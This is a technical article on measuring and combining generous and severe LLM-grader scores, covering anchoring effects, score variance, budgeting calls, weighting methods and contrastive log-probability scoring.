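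Across all 48 combinations of model and wording, including some that described the code's author or the consequences of a mistake, the two rates moved almost in step, with 0.994 points of false alarms for each extra point of faults caught. Shahriar and colleagues compare changing the wording to turning a volume knob, because it makes a model more or less likely to answer "vulnerable" without making it better at finding vulnerabilities.

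But these models could barely do the task. If a grader flags code at random, its rates of missed faults and false alarms add up to 100%, and in every cell of the table the two rates add up to between 90% and 100%. When a grader can hardly tell faulty code from harmless code, lowering one rate has to raise the other by about as much. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what a severe question would do for a grader that is good at its task.

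Some of the extra catches were also lucky. In one condition, GPT-5.2 correctly changed nine verdicts from safe to vulnerable but named the actual fault in only two, so a developer who counts only verdicts would overstate how many faults the model identified.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested graders on an easier task, deciding whether short Python programs met their written requirements. Each program came in a correct and a buggy version. The plain prompt asked only for a yes or no, while the longest prompt also told the model to explain any "no" and fix the code. On one benchmark, the longest prompt cut the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

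The longest prompt made GPT-4o stricter, but also worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones. Under the plain prompt, it accepted 64% of correct programs and only 4% of buggy ones. Under the longest prompt, that 60-point gap shrank to about 12. GPT-4o had missed few bugs under the plain prompt, so the added suspicion mostly led it to reject correct code. The prompt required the verdict before the explanation, so the request for faults may have been enough by itself to change the verdict.

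The effect was milder for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, the longest prompt lowered its acceptance of buggy programs from 2.4% to 0.6% and raised its rejection of correct ones from 26% to 36%. When prompts asked for explanations, the five models together attributed 48% of their wrong rejections to faulty logic, often without giving an example that would make the program fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement the task did not contain. A grading prompt can guard against both errors by requiring the grader to give a failing input and quote the requirement the program breaks.

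## Running the two prompts without one score influencing the other

Asking for the generous and severe scores in one conversation is the quickest way to get both, but the second score may then depend on the first. People's estimates also shift towards numbers they have just seen, even irrelevant ones, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

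### What an earlier score does to the next one

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring in graders in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, with five each of summaries, code reviews, creative pieces and factual answers. Eight models scored every text from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The first prompt had no history, the second described the text as a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which was really a random number between 0 and 3.99. Each text's score should have been the same in all three conditions because the text did not change.

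Each model scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). This produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third condition with the first, counting a score of at least 4 as a pass.

| Grader | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
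| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

All eight drops in score except Llama 3.1 8B's are larger than chance would explain. Both rises in pass rate could be due to chance. A small drop in score can turn many passes into fails when many scores are just above the pass mark, which is probably why Gemma lost more passes than DeepSeek. Scores fell by an average of only 0.05 for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Temperature made no clear difference.

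The presence of an earlier score seemed to matter more than its size. For one creative piece, GPT-4.1 with no history put 93% of its probability on a score beginning with 5. With an earlier score in its history, it put almost all of its probability on a score beginning with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the history had little effect on two larger Llama models.

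One summary that GPT-4.1 scored in the same study is a counterexample, because the size of the earlier score mattered a great deal. The summary's average score fell from 4.25 with no history to 3.82 with one, but the score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. A straight line through these results gives about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 and 4.2 after a 3.9, which is almost the average with no history.

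Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. Asking the model to reason through each criterion before scoring increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. When they warned it to disregard earlier scores, the drop was 0.46 points but no longer depended on the size of the earlier score.

The warning worked better on a company's real data, 441 checks of messaging campaigns that people had labelled compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 219 of them right. On those 219, GPT-4.1 was right 76.3% of the time with no history, but only 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label as the earlier verdict. With the warning, it was right 74.4% of the time with or without the wrong label. With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label lowered its accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors with no history, but only 11.3% when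 the prompt included the wrong label. Since the warning worked in one test and failed in the other, it is safer to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

The third condition also added the attempt number and rearranged the information about the text, so the earlier score may not explain the whole drop. Putting an irrelevant number where the earlier score appeared would help separate these causes. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise the next one.

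### Keeping the two calls apart

A severe score left in the conversation may well pull the generous score down, because it would look much like the "prior score" in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, although they did not test a generous and severe pair. Suppose an essay gets a 4.0 from the generous prompt and a 2.6 from the severe one in separate calls. If a visible earlier score pulls the next one 0.4 points towards it, running the severe prompt first in the same conversation would lower the generous score to 3.6.

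| Arrangement | Generous | Severe | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| One conversation, severe first | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| One conversation, generous first | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The order of the prompts changes the average by 0.4 points, and a developer who always used the same order would never notice. Comments can have the same effect as scores, so neither call should include the other's comments.

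Asking for both scores in a single reply has a similar problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), six models scored several criteria in one prompt, and changing the order of the criteria changed the scores. An overall impression of a text can also influence the scores for separate criteria, which is known as a halo effect. Sunkavalli halved this effect by scoring each criterion in its own call, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used separate calls in its main runs for the same reason. Scoring four criteria under two stances this way takes eight calls per essay.

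Anchoring can also be useful when a developer controls it. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests prompts that include a scored example from the same category to help the grader use its scale consistently. Some systems also have graders exchange scores, but developers should save the independent scores first.

Each call should start a new conversation that contains the shared instructions, one stance and the output, with no revision history. Both prompts should use the same fixed version of the model. Alternating between them is better than finishing all the generous calls first, because otherwise a change in the model halfway through would look like an effect of stance. In Sunkavalli's study, for example, one of the 12 models became unavailable partway through when its provider classed it as outdated. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four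 of the five version changes that Sunkavalli examined.

### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Two separate calls can give different scores even when the prompt is identical. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored the same answers 50 times each on a 1-to-10 scale. The scores for a single answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives one score a 95% margin of error of ±1.2 points.

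The gap between two scores is noisier still. If r is the number of calls per prompt, its margin is 1.96 × 0.6 × √(2/r):

| Calls per prompt | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the gap, in points | ±1.7 | ±1.0 | ±0.7 | ±0.5 | ±0.4 |

If the generous prompt gives an essay a 7 and the severe prompt gives it a 6, one call each is too few to show that the stance made the difference, because scores also vary randomly from call to call. This noise nearly disappears when the scores are averaged over 100 outputs.

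Yagubyan also had the models choose the better of two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the majority, and it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Some of this variation came from the order of the answers, which changed between runs, because both models often favored one position. The study covers only 29 tasks and two small, older models from one company, so its figures are a rough guide to other graders.

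Setting the temperature to 0 makes a grader more repeatable. In Yagubyan's test, it lowered the share of minority choices from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. But it can also make a grader more sensitive to wording. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B compare pairs of answers under 48 wordings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced their measure of disagreement between repeated calls from 0.354 to 0.006, but raised their measure of dependence on wording from 0.011 to 0.054.

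A model at temperature 0 always takes its most likely option, which can exaggerate or hide the effect of stance. Suppose a grader is choosing between a 3 and a 4, and the chance of a 4 is 55% under the generous prompt and 45% under the severe one. Over many calls at an ordinary temperature, the average scores differ by 0.1 points. At temperature 0, the grader gives a 4 under the generous prompt and a 3 under the severe one, a difference of a full point. If the chances were 95% and 55%, the averages would differ by 0.4 points, but at temperature 0 the grader would give a 4 under both prompts. Averaging several calls at an ordinary temperature is therefore a better way to measure the effect of stance on one output than using a single call at temperature 0.

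Perfect repeatability also doesn't show that the scores are any good. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a grader gave 20 responses the same scores in both runs. Identical scores give a reliability of 1.000 even if every score is wrong. Rewording the prompt can still reveal error in such a grader, though three wordings give only a rough estimate. In a simulation of a perfectly repeatable grader, the estimate averaged 0.865, but 90% of the results fell between 0.667 and 0.988.

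### How much scores vary when only the wording changes

A generous and a severe prompt have to use different words, and different words can change a score even when they ask for the same thing. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this with 25 graders and 880 items. Each grader judged an item twice with one wording and twice with another that asked the same question. The measure is

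effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement with itself on the same wording.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it repeated its rating 99.8% of the time with the same wording and 79.2% of the time with the other, an effect of −20.6 percentage points. The averages for all four tasks leave out graders that were too inconsistent to measure:

| Task | Effect of rewording (percentage points) |
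|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | −5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 |

Much of the first figure is due to the five-point scale. When the team merged the ratings into high and low, the effect shrank to −7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point on that scale.

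The subtraction can make an inconsistent grader look insensitive to wording. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 62.8% of the time when the other wording was used, so rewording seemed to have almost no effect. But the grader already changed more than a third of its ratings when the wording stayed the same, which left little consistency for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore disregard any result where a grader agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

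The software around the model can also affect repeatability. When the team ran Haiku inside an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time, its agreement with itself on coherence dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%. Earlier answers in the same batch may have influenced later ones, but the program also hid the temperature setting, so the cause is unclear. Repeatability should be measured in the same set-up used for the real grading.

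If a severe prompt changes 25% of a grader's ratings, rewording alone could account for most of that. The average shift is more informative than the share of ratings that changed, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel in the average. But a wording can raise or lower the average by itself, as some of Zhang and Li's polite and rude wordings did. An evaluator can check for this by writing several paraphrases of each stance.

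### Separating stance from wording

Suppose a developer writes three generous and three severe prompts and uses all six to score the same large set of essays. The average scores are:

| Paraphrase | Generous | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Second | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Third | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Average | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The gap is 1.0 point. The averages within each stance have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.2²/3 + 0.2²/3) = 0.16. With only six averages, the 95% margin is 2.78 times that, or ±0.45. This is smaller than the gap, so the stance has a clear effect. A developer with one prompt of each kind could have found a gap anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. If the standard deviation had been 0.6, the margin would have been ±1.36, and the same one-point gap could have come from wording alone.

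The paraphrases of a stance should be equally strong. "Look for serious faults" and "list every flaw, however small" are both severe, but the second is much more severe.

When there are few calls per wording, random variation can look like an effect of wording. For a single output,

apparent variance between wordings = true variance between wordings + variance between repeated calls ÷ calls per wording.

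Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by giving Qwen the same prompt under different labels, so that the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per label, the uncorrected measure was 0.041. Subtracting the part due to random variation brought it to −0.005. In another test, Qwen3.6 seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 before the correction (0.025 against 0.019) but was less sensitive after it (0.005 against 0.018). The correction needs at least two calls for each combination of output and wording, because one call can't show how much the score varies when nothing changes.

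### Dividing a fixed number of calls

A developer with a limited budget has to choose between more outputs, more paraphrases and more repeats. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the error in an average score. Adapted to the gap between two stances that grade the same outputs, it becomes

variance of the gap = D²/N + 2 × [W²/V + I²/(N × V) + E²/(N × V × R)].

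N is the number of outputs, V is the number of paraphrases per stance and R is the number of repeats. The other letters are standard deviations. D measures how much the effect of stance varies between outputs, and W measures how much the average score varies between paraphrases of one stance. I measures how much the effect of a paraphrase varies between outputs, and E measures the random variation between identical calls.

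Suppose D is 0.5 points, W is 0.2, I is 0.3 and E is 0.5. These are four ways to spend 1,200 calls:

| Outputs | Paraphrases per stance | Repeats | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10 | ±0.58 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | ±0.56 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 | ±0.26 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | ±0.23 |

With one paraphrase per stance, grading ten times as many outputs barely reduces the uncertainty, because W²/V doesn't depend on the number of outputs. Leaving this term out makes the result look far more certain than it is. Messing simulated this with chatbot matches judged by one grader using one prompt. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time.

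The best way to split the calls depends on the task. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score and wording alone for less than 0.5%, although some wordings affected some graders more than others. On a multiple-choice test, asking every question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using a pilot study to choose the split. A pilot for a prompt pair could use 30 outputs, three paraphrases of each prompt and two calls for each combination of output and paraphrase, or 360 calls in all.

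Paraphrases matter when a developer wants to know whether severity in general changes the scores. A developer who will use only one exact pair of prompts doesn't need to know how other wordings would change the scores and should use the calls to grade more outputs, though the result then applies only to that pair.

Varying a prompt can help even when its stance stays fixed. Xu and colleagues compared ten calls that listed the score descriptions in different orders with ten that kept the same order. Scores from the varied calls correlated better with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons and were never clearly worse. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement. All these calls ran at temperature 0, where repeating an identical prompt adds little. A generous and severe pair can use the same method if both prompts go through the same set of orders.

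Repeats are most useful when each output's individual score matters, for instance when it decides whether a student passes. Some outputs need more repeats than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, simulated a method that begins with about 20 calls for each of 1,000 responses and then gives extra calls to those whose scores vary most. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the largest error in any response's average score was 0.27 points after 50,000 calls with this method, compared with 0.29 after 100,000 calls divided equally. Even this method averaged 50 calls per response, which is too many for most projects.

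The principle also works on a small scale. Suppose one essay's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and another's 0.9, and there are 20 calls to share between them:

| Calls for the steadier essay | Calls for the other | Standard errors | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.09 and 0.28 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.13 and 0.23 | 0.036 |

The second row follows Saha and colleagues' rule, which divides calls in proportion to variance. This reduces the larger of the two errors but leaves the average squared error unchanged. The third row divides calls in proportion to the standard deviation, which gives the smallest average squared error and the most precise estimate of the gap between an essay's generous and severe scores. If the severe scores have three times the standard deviation of the generous ones, the severe prompt should get three times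 as many calls.

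## Combining the two scores

The two prompts give each output two scores, and a developer usually needs one. The developer can average the scores, take the lower one or weight them using human scores. The developer can also use the gap between the scores to choose outputs for human review, or have the two graders discuss the output.

### What an average removes

The model of level, slope and noise shows what averaging can correct. Let m be the average human score and q an output's quality, so that its human score is m + q. The generous prompt's level is g points above m, and the severe prompt's is h points below it:

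generous score = m + g + b₁q + n₁

severe score = m − h + b₂q + n₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are the slopes, and n₁ and n₂ are the noise. The error of the average is then

average − human score = (g − h)/2 + [(b₁ + b₂)/2 − 1] × q + (n₁ + n₂)/2.

The first term is the bias, which disappears only when g and h are equal. In *Beyond Consensus*, the study of Korean essays and news summaries, the midpoint of the severe and generous averages was 0.334 points below the human average on essays, while the neutral prompt was 0.141 below. On summaries, the midpoint was 0.335 below and the neutral prompt 0.350 below. Averaging the pair instead of using the neutral prompt would therefore have more than doubled the bias on essays and barely changed it on summaries.

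The second term is compression. The average's slope lies halfway between the two slopes, so two compressed graders produce a compressed average.

The third term is noise, which averaging does reduce. If each prompt's noise has standard deviation σ and the correlation between the two noises is r, the noise in the average has standard deviation σ√((1 + r)/2). When σ is 0.5, the average has noise of 0.35 if r is 0 and 0.47 if r is 0.8. A model reading the same text twice probably makes many of the same mistakes, so r may be high. Averaging two calls with a neutral prompt would also reduce the random part of the noise, so that average, corrected for its level, is the fairest baseline for a pair.

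### An invented example

These six essays and their scores are invented:

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Generous | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Severe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Gap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The root-mean-square error is 1.155 for the generous scores, 1.354 for the severe scores and 0.540 for the average of the two. The generous scores are exactly one point too high overall, and subtracting 1 from each reduces their error to 0.577. Correcting the level therefore accounts for about 94% of the average's improvement over the generous scores, and it doesn't require a second prompt.

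The average does so well here because the severe scores are 1.17 points too low overall, which nearly cancels the generous prompt's extra point. A developer needs human scores to know that 1 is the right amount to subtract. Averaging can be done without them, but then the developer can't know whether the two shifts cancel.

The severe prompt helps by separating E from F, which the generous prompt tied at 5. It also separates C from D, which people scored the same. The combined scores are still compressed, because the slopes of 0.6 and 0.7 average 0.65. The weakest essay still scores a point too high and the strongest half a point too low.

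### Averaging over similar prompts

The evidence for averaging is stronger when all the prompts ask for the same thing. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Gemma 3 27B rated the quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from one to four stars, using only their titles and abstracts. The study ran each of 58 similar prompts ten times per article and used one researcher's scores as the reference.

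The fairest comparison uses ten calls for both a mix of prompt wordings and a single wording. In 11 of 15 sets of prompts, scores from the mix correlated better with the human scores than scores from the best single wording. The gains were small. In one set, the correlation was 0.348 for a typical wording, 0.357 for the best and 0.373 for the mix.

Repeating a prompt helped less because only 3.1% of scores changed between runs of the prompts in that set. The model also gave nearly every article three stars (2,643 of 2,780 in one run). Averaging over different wordings can show which of those articles were close to a two or a four.

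The study also gave five other models one call per prompt. For each model, the average score over all 58 prompts correlated better with the human scores than the score from any single prompt did. Qwen3 32B, for example, reached 0.433, compared with 0.326 for its best single prompt. But the average uses 58 calls and a single prompt uses only one, so averaging out noise could explain much of the gain.

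These results don't show that averaging generous and severe scores works well. One set of prompts asked for the lowest score an article might get, which is a kind of severity. Its typical correlation was 0.283, compared with 0.348 for similar prompts without that request. A developer with a budget of ten calls per output should compare five generous and five severe calls with ten differently worded neutral ones.

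### Taking the lower score

Taking the lower score makes sense when accepting a bad output does much more harm than rejecting a good one, and the faults that the severe prompt finds are usually real. But the lower score is nearly always the severe one. In the invented example it is the severe score for all six essays, so the generous calls don't affect the result, and the error is 1.354.

Taking the lower score also tends to select the one that noise has pushed down. Even if both calls used the same prompt, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the lower of the two scores would average 0.56σ below the grader's mean score.

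A slight preference for lower scores may help a grader pick the better response. Wang and colleagues lowered each probability-weighted average score according to how far the score might plausibly fall below it. On one test set, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 79.3% to 79.9%. A stronger preference, using the lowest score with at least about a 1% chance, reduced accuracy to 84.3% for GPT-4o and 76.0% for Llama.

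For yes/no verdicts, taking the lower score means that a single rejection decides the result. Jain and colleagues tested different rejection thresholds on their 14 graders of programming feedback. Rejecting any comment that at least four graders had rejected caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid fell from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8. But the team needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. A threshold of one would have caught about three-quarters of the invalid comments and rejected up to 42% of the valid ones.

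### Fitting weights to human scores

With a sample of human-scored outputs, a regression can choose the weights:

estimate = c + w₁ × generous score + w₂ × severe score.

The constant c corrects the level, while the weights can stretch a compressed scale and favor the less noisy prompt. Rearranging the formula gives

estimate = c + (w₁ + w₂) × average + ½(w₁ − w₂) × gap,

so if the regression returns equal weights, the gap adds nothing to the average.

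On the six invented essays, the best weights are 1.15 for the generous score and 0.35 for the severe one, with a constant of −2.24. They reduce the error to 0.33 when tested on the same essays they were fitted to. If the weights for each essay are fitted to the other five instead, the error is 0.70, which is worse than the plain average.

With a small sample, adding the same amount to every score is safer than also fitting a slope, but sometimes it isn't enough. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a human expert rated 180 outputs an average of 0.79 points higher than the grader did. The difference was 0.40 points for outputs that the grader had rated 4 or 5, and 1.44 for those it had rated 1 or 2. Adding 0.79 to every score would leave the first group 0.39 too high and the second 0.65 too low. A fitted slope could correct both. The expert could see the grader's scores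 while rating, so the real differences may be larger.

All fitted weights rely on new outputs resembling the labelled ones. Jain and colleagues estimated each grader's acceptance and catch rates from labelled feedback, then used these rates to correct the estimated share of other models' feedback that was valid. Extending the labels from one model's feedback to six models' took roughly 200 hours of human work. With labels for five models, the largest error averaged 1.2 percentage points. With labels for one model, the method only matched the four-rejection rule, and with none its error was 15.8 points. The method also assumes that a grader is equally good at judging every model's feedback.

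The best weights may differ from one output to the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a separate predictor for each of ten graders. Each predictor uses features such as the text's length, complexity and topic to estimate the chance that its grader's score will be close to the human one. The system then picks the graders with the highest chances and uses those chances as weights. If a score of 4 has a chance of 0.8 and a score of 2 has a chance of 0.4, the weighted average is 3.33, while the unweighted average is 3.

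The table shows how well three methods ranked answers based on retrieved documents, measured by Kendall's tau against human scores. Groundedness means the documents support the answer. The completeness results are for three separate datasets.

| Weights | Groundedness | Completeness, ALCE | Completeness, ASQA | Completeness, QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Fitted once by regression | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
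| Predicted for each answer | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Fixed weights did better than equal weights on groundedness but worse on all three completeness datasets. Predicting reliability for each answer worked best throughout, though the predictors carried over only partly to new subject areas. Separate attempts to correct graders that scored too high or too low sometimes made the bias worse. Two prompts on one model offer less choice than ten different models, and nobody seems to have tried this method on a pair of prompts.

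A deeper problem with weighting graders by how well they agree with each other is that they may agree because they all like long, tidy answers rather than because they recognize quality. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that in a simple model with both influences, the two can't be told apart even with unlimited scores. Their remedy is to have graders rescore some outputs after a rewrite that changes the formatting or length but is meant to preserve the quality. Graders whose scores change a lot generally get less weight. With panels of 11 small open-weight models, the method had a smaller average error than plain averaging on all six datasets with numerical scores. The error was 0.701 instead of 0.753 on news summaries, and 0.508 instead of 1.089 on Yelp reviews. The method still used labelled data to choose its settings.

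The generous and severe scores are especially likely to reflect the same preferences because both come from one model. If the model adds half a point for length under both prompts, the average also rises by half a point. The gap between the scores stays the same, so it can't be used to detect this preference.

### Using the gap to choose outputs for review

Subtracting the severe score from the generous one gives

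gap = (g + h) + (b₁ − b₂) × q + (n₁ − n₂).

If the two slopes are equal, the gap is the same for every output apart from noise, so it gives no information about any particular output. If the slopes differ, the gap varies with quality, which the average already measures. The gap can flag doubtful outputs only if stance changes the scores of some outputs more than those of others of the same quality, perhaps because the rubric doesn't settle how to score them.

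Let D be the standard deviation of that extra effect and E the standard deviation of repeated calls. With R calls per prompt, the share of the variation in the gap that reflects the outputs themselves, for outputs of equal quality, is

D² / (D² + 2E²/R).

If D and E are both half a point, the share is 33% with one call per prompt and 71% with five. The ends of the scale can also hide doubt, since a generous prompt can't raise a score that is already at the maximum.

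In the invented example, essays D and E have the largest gaps. If a person corrected those two scores, the error of the average would fall from 0.54 to 0.46. Correcting the scores of two essays chosen at random would lower it to 0.43 on average. Essay A has the largest error but only a medium-sized gap.

No study seems to have tested whether the gap between a generous and a severe score predicts disagreement between people. The nearest evidence comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three researchers classified 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat. Seven open-weight models then classified the same texts under 64 versions of each prompt, which included or left out parts such as the definition and the classification rules. If p is the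 share of versions that led to a "yes", the measure of disagreement is 2p(1 − p), which runs from 0 to 0.5. These are the results for four of the models on the seven tasks where people agreed most:

| Model | Texts on which people agreed | Texts on which people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.041 | 0.165 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 |

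For every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest of the seven, changing the prompt changed the verdict more often on texts that people disagreed about. Repeating one prompt ten times was less reliable, and clearly identified the contested texts for only three models. This suggests that the gap between a generous and a severe score might also help identify contested texts, but the 64 prompts didn't take opposite stances, and the verdicts were yes or no.

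Evidence from numerical scores is weaker. Wang and colleagues checked whether a grader spread its probability over more scores when human raters disagreed. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between spread and disagreement was 0.24 for helpfulness and 0.36 for correctness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity. Using the spread to flag contested outputs would therefore miss many of them.

Some projects already use disagreement between graders to decide which cases need further review. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) has three models judge each case independently and sends any case they label differently to a fourth, GPT-6 Astra. That rule suits graders with the same instructions, but a generous and a severe prompt are supposed to give different scores. The developer therefore has to learn the usual gap first and send on only the outputs whose scores differ by more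 than that.

Yes/no verdicts are more promising if each grader errs in only one direction. If the generous grader never rejects a good output and the severe grader never accepts a bad one, every verdict they share is correct, and a person needs to review only the disagreements. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that, on answers where nearly all of their 60 graders agreed, some graders erred only by accepting bad answers and others only by rejecting good ones. The rule fails when both graders miss the same flaw and accept the same bad output.

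### Letting the two graders discuss

The two graders can also discuss a text, in the hope that each will correct the other's exaggerations. *Beyond Consensus* tested such discussions with the same six models, 600 essays and 700 summaries as its single-call runs. A severe and a generous grader first scored each text separately. In each of four further rounds, they saw each other's previous scores and reasons and could revise their own. The final score was the average of the two graders' last scores.

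The study also ran two variants. In one, both graders had the same neutral prompt. In the other, the graders kept their opposite stances and saw each other's reasons with all numbers removed. All figures are averages over the six models.

| Arrangement | Essays: mean | Error | Rank correlation | Summaries: mean | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
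| One neutral grader | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Two neutral graders, discussing | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Severe and generous, discussing | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Severe and generous, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The severe and generous graders agreed less with people than a single neutral grader did, measured by both error and ranking. Their final scores were below the midpoint of the separate severe and generous scores, by 0.25 points on essays and 0.12 on summaries.

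The wording of the prompts in later rounds may explain part of the drop. In the essay prompt, the generous grader must lower any score it gave without evidence, while the severe grader "may" raise a score that was too harsh. The summary prompt treats the two graders more equally, and the drop below the midpoint was half as large for summaries.

The graders usually came to agree with each other, but a shrinking gap between their scores was not a reliable sign of accuracy. With Qwen3.5-9B, the gap on essays fell from 1.00 to 0.09 after one exchange, at a score far below the human average. With Gemma 3 27B, the graders also nearly agreed, but at a score close to the human average, so their error was about the same as the neutral prompt's.

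Discussion without opposite stances did less harm. Two neutral graders did somewhat worse than one on essays and about the same on summaries, where the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.32). For the largest Qwen model, neutral discussion lowered the error on both tasks, from 0.938 to 0.864 and from 0.799 to 0.734.

The team hid the scores to test for anchoring, in which seeing a low number would pull the generous grader down. With the scores hidden, the average error rose on both tasks and the graders' final scores were further apart, so seeing them seems to have helped the graders coordinate.

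Giving the two roles to different models did not solve the problem either. The best mixed pair had an error of 0.639 on essays and 0.505 on summaries, while Gemma 3 27B alone with a neutral prompt had 0.528 and 0.414. The error also depended heavily on which model was severe. With Gemma 3 27B as the severe grader and Qwen3.5-9B as the generous one, the error on essays was 0.746, but with the roles swapped it was 1.143.

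The study's tables don't include the error from averaging the two separate scores, so we don't know exactly how much error the discussion adds. On essays, the error generally rose after the first exchange, which suggests that a developer who already has both scores should average them and skip the later rounds.

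## Comparing the output's probability under two opposite prompts

With generous and severe prompts, the grader writes a score. The method of opposite contexts instead compares how likely the model is to write the output being graded after a prompt for a good response and after a prompt for a bad one.

The log-probability of a whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the output y answers the question q and has tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

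score(y) = Σ [log P(yₜ | c+, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | c−, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁)],

where c+ is the good-response prompt and c− the bad-response prompt.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, illustrate the idea with a user who writes "I hate my teacher" and a reply that begins "That is". A prompt that demands ethical replies makes "not" a more likely next word, while a prompt that allows anything makes "good" more likely. With invented probabilities, the reply "That is not kind" would score as follows:

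| Token | Probability after c+ | Probability after c− | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| not | 0.20 | 0.05 | +1.39 |
| kind | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.69 |
| Whole reply | 0.0006 | 0.000075 | +2.08 |

If "good" has a probability of 0.02 after c+ and 0.16 after c−, the good-response prompt, then the reply "That is good" is eight times as likely after c−. Its score is −2.08, the negative of the natural logarithm of 8.

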